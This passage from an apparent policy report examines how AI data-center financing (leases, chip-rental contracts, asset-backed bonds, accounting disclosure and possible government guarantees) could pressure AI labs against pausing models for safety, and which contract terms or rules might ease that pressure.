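Lenders and suppliers have an obvious reason to oppose rules that would leave data centers unused, but showing that this has influenced their lobbying is much harder. Nvidia, for example, has openly opposed chip export limits, which reduce its new sales but don't idle chips that someone has already financed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has helped fund a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, but it mainly owns shares in AI companies and doesn't lend against their data centers.

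A lender may also have less reason to lobby than its borrower. If the government stopped a lab from using a model, the lab would normally still owe its rent, and the lender would lose money only if the lab and any guarantor couldn't pay. Nvidia and Broadcom have more at stake than most lenders.

Public records may not settle the question. US lobbying disclosures list the bills and agencies a company tried to influence, but the company doesn't have to explain why. A chip maker that lobbied against a pause in AI training might be protecting its future sales, the financing it has guaranteed, or both.

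## Which rules or contract terms could reduce the pressure?

Contract terms that let labs resell compute or postpone payments could help them most directly. Disclosure would work more slowly, by helping lenders notice risky commitments before a lab has signed too many. Government guarantees might give a lab more time, but they could also encourage it to borrow more. Meanwhile, US regulators have made one kind of data-center debt easier to sell.

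### Would better disclosure help?

Van Nieuwerburgh wants companies to disclose more about their lease options and residual value guarantees, and wants a better map of who is exposed to whom. Moody's noted in comments reported by Fortune (2026) that current US rules can leave both a likely renewal and the guarantee out of a tenant's liabilities.

At Hyperion, for example, Meta could show what it would owe at each of its four renewal dates, both if it stayed and if it left a campus that had lost half its value. Its published maximum exposure doesn't show how the risk changes over time.

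Investors also need to see when several holdings depend on the same company. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that the usual asset categories can hide this. Suppose a pension fund has $2 billion in each of three funds, and OpenAI's payments support 10%, 30% and 50% of the funds' assets. Then $1.8 billion of the pension fund's money depends on OpenAI, but a report organized by type of investment wouldn't show it.

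Disclosing all of a lab's commitments could limit new ones, because lenders might charge more or refuse to finance them. Disclosure can't reduce payments the lab has already agreed to make, and if the lab is already in trouble, it might scare lenders away and increase the pressure. Companies would also have to spend money preparing the figures, and competitors might learn how long a lab planned to keep a site.

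The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, has started to study the subject. Its investor advisers discussed leased technology and circular AI deals in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026). In April 2026, FASB's chair, Rich Jones, added a research project on data centers, their financing and private credit, CFO Dive reported. The project may lead to a new standard, but it doesn't change any rules by itself.

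FASB went further on private credit in May, when it began a formal disclosure project. Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes* reports that the board limited the project to investment companies. So it would cover funds that lend to AI projects, but not the hyperscalers and labs that promise to pay rent. One board member, Marsha Hunt, warned that disclosure rules add costs even where the amounts are unimportant. Jones also mentioned a project on payments to customers, which could affect how suppliers report deals like AMD's warrants.

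The SEC has also encouraged disclosure. Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the agency, said in May that data-center deals were raising many accounting questions and showed the importance of "clear disclosure", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). Her speech did not create a new requirement.

Standard-setters seem unlikely to make companies report much larger lease liabilities soon. The IASB (2026), which sets international standards, concluded in July that its lease standard was working as intended, and plans to look for ways to make the standard less costly to apply. FASB's review had found that the US lease rules gave investors useful information but cost companies more than expected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lease Accounting Rules Cost More Than Expected, US Review Finds* (2025). Requiring more detailed notes about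 options and guarantees would be a smaller change.

### What did the SEC staff change for data-center bonds?

In a securitization, an issuer sells bonds and repays them with income from particular assets. After the 2008 crisis, US regulators generally required the sponsor of such a deal to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. A sponsor that shares the losses has more reason to check whether the assets are sound.

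On July 29, 2026, SEC staff agreed that some data-center bonds fall outside this rule. The law firm Latham & Watkins had asked for the decision only six days earlier. Dechert, another law firm, takes the quick reply as a sign that the staff want to make data-center financing easier.

The legal argument depends on the definition of an asset-backed security, which must be backed mainly by "self-liquidating" financial assets, such as loans that turn into cash as borrowers repay them. A data center remains after its owner repays the bonds, and its income depends partly on how well an operator finds customers and controls costs. The staff's position also frees these deals from related rules on conflicts of interest and on reporting due diligence done by outside firms.

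Sponsors welcomed the SEC exemption. Kevin Fingeret, a Latham partner, said the old requirements had forced sponsors into ownership structures that didn't always suit their aims (Almazora, 2026, *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*). Latham also says market participants had followed the rules out of caution, without being sure they applied.

The immediate effect may be small. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS* (2026) notes that the sponsor already owns all the issuer's equity in some existing deals. According to Latham, debt in these deals is at most 70% of a data center's appraised value, so the sponsor of a $1 billion site would have at least $300 million of equity, compared with about $50 million under a 5% rule. Some older deals also have the retention requirement written into their contracts, so it will still apply unless the parties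 amend them.

However, Orion Mountainspring, a securitization lawyer at Orrick, expects the change to let sponsors put in less of their own money over time, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. Like lenders that sell their loans, sponsors with little of their own money at risk might become less careful.

The decision has no legal force, and the SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it. It is also narrower than the term "data-center bonds" suggests. Dechert thinks bonds repaid mainly from long leases, with little for an operator to do, are more likely to remain under the old rules. Many large AI campuses have such leases. Latham's request described buildings, power systems, cooling and land, but didn't mention chips.

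The market for data-center asset-backed bonds is also still fairly small. Almazora puts new issuance at $15.5 billion in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020. The change doesn't affect commercial mortgage-backed securities, which finance more data centers. Cheaper bonds could ease the pressure on labs by lowering rents, or add to it by leading developers to build more capacity that needs long commitments.

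### Which contract terms would make waiting cheaper?

A right to resell unused compute would let a lab earn money during a delay. Suppose a lab owes $1 billion a month for chips reserved for training and postpones the training for two months to run more safety tests. The tests need few chips and the lab has no other use for the rest, so it could resell that compute to help cover the $2 billion it owes for those months.

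| Situation | Resale price, as a share of what the lab pays | Income from resale | Cost the lab can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract bans resale | None | $0 | $2.0bn |
| Only this lab waits | 80% | $1.6bn | $0.4bn |
| All large labs wait | 20% | $0.4bn | $1.6bn |

*A hypothetical two-month delay. The lab owes its supplier $2 billion in every row.*

The right to resell chips makes delaying training more attractive because a lab can earn income from chips it would otherwise use for training, though it still owes the same payments. This right is worth least when all labs pause training together, because they all try to resell chips just as the largest buyers leave the market. The resale price probably wouldn't fall to zero, since companies would still need chips to run existing models.

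Resale also has a safety drawback, because if only one lab waits, the company most eager to rent its chips may be a rival that wants to train faster. The contract could exclude rivals, but that would lower the price the lab could charge. Suppliers may also object to resale because the lab would compete with them for customers. But they have accepted flexible terms in some deals, such as Nvidia's capacity agreements with AI clouds.

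A right to defer payments would be more useful in an industry-wide stop, because it doesn't depend on finding another customer. Deferring $2 billion for six months at 9% annual interest would cost about $90 million. The lab would still owe the $2 billion, but it would be less likely to run out of cash during the stop. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom already allow this for some chip rent.

An SPV that has borrowed to buy chips must usually repay its lenders on schedule, so it would need a cash reserve or a guarantor to cover any rent that a lab defers. If every lab deferred at once, even a large supplier might struggle.

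A right to cancel gives a lab the most freedom but makes the data center harder to finance, since lenders want a tenant who will stay until they are repaid. Labs pay higher prices for this freedom, as Anthropic does for short-term compute. Anthropic also risks losing its SpaceX compute, because either company will be able to end the contracts on 90 days' notice. A lab could avoid that risk by paying a fee for a right to cancel that only it could use.

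### Who should pay if a safety problem stops a model?

A safety suspension clause would set out what happens if a regulator orders a lab to stop using a model or if testing finds a serious danger. For example, the lab might pay half its normal bill for up to three months and add the unpaid half to the end of the contract. On a bill of $1 billion a month, this would postpone up to $1.5 billion.

Anthropic can reportedly exit its main cloud contracts if a supplier breaches them or fails to deliver capacity. The reported exit rights don't cover an order to stop using Claude, but Anthropic may have other protections in the terms it blacked out when it published the contracts.

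General contract terms may not help much. A force majeure clause can excuse a company from its obligations after events outside its control, such as a government order, but many of these clauses don't excuse payments. Equipment leases often include a stricter "hell-or-high-water" clause, which requires the lessee to pay whatever happens. Lenders value this certainty, so they would probably charge more to finance a lease that allowed safety suspensions.

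Choosing what should trigger the clause would also be hard. If the lab could decide alone, it might claim a safety problem whenever demand was weak. If only a government order counted, a lab that found a danger itself would have to keep paying in full, so it would have less reason to stop voluntarily. An independent evaluator could decide instead. The lab should probably still pay part of the bill, because it can do much more than its supplier to prevent the problem.

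Investors could also change the conditions on their funding. Instead of setting a revenue target, as Google did for Anthropic, an investor could accept other evidence of financial health, such as a large cash balance or long-term customer contracts. It could also extend a revenue target's deadline by as long as the law requires the lab to wait. A 60-day wait would move a March 31 deadline to May 30.

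Investors might also release money when a lab completes an outside safety evaluation. But safety is harder to measure than revenue, and a lab might look for an evaluation it was sure to pass. Sustainability-linked loans, which charge less interest if a company meets environmental or social goals, have drawn similar criticism for setting targets that are too easy.

### Should governments guarantee AI infrastructure?

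In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started a public dispute when she told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could make chip financing cheaper and let companies borrow more against their chips. Later that day, she wrote that the word had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. Sam Altman wrote the next day that the company did not "have or want" government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one lab failed, others would take its place.

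OpenAI was open to some forms of public support. In October, it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centers, and to consider grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers. Altman also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US chip factories.

US policy also left room for such support. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative to help finance large data-center projects, possibly through loans and loan guarantees. Two weeks after Friar's remarks, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Supporting a project in advance is different from rescuing a failed lab, but taxpayers can still lose money.

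Critics worry about moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose lenders expect to lose $600 million on a $10 billion loan. If they think there is an even chance that the government would cover any loss, they expect to lose only $300 million and can charge less interest. The lab may then borrow more, although the project is no safer and taxpayers now bear the other $300 million in expected losses. This can happen without any government promise, as long as lenders believe the government would step in during a crisis, whatever officials say beforehand.

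Supporters reply that compute has strategic value. A country may need it for defense and scientific research, and private investors may build too little because they don't receive all the benefits. US officials also worry about falling behind China. This is a reasonable argument for keeping data centers running, but a weaker one for protecting the people who financed them. Much of the fiber from the telecom boom kept working after its original owners went bankrupt. A government could buy capacity from a failed company, or sign up as a customer, and let shareholders and lenders take their losses. Altman has suggested that governments could build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits.

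A government guarantee of a lab's rent could reduce pressure on the lab if it came with conditions such as outside testing or lower payments during an ordered pause. But it would also give the government a financial stake in keeping the lab's models in use, and officials could become more reluctant to order a pause that might leave taxpayers paying the rent.
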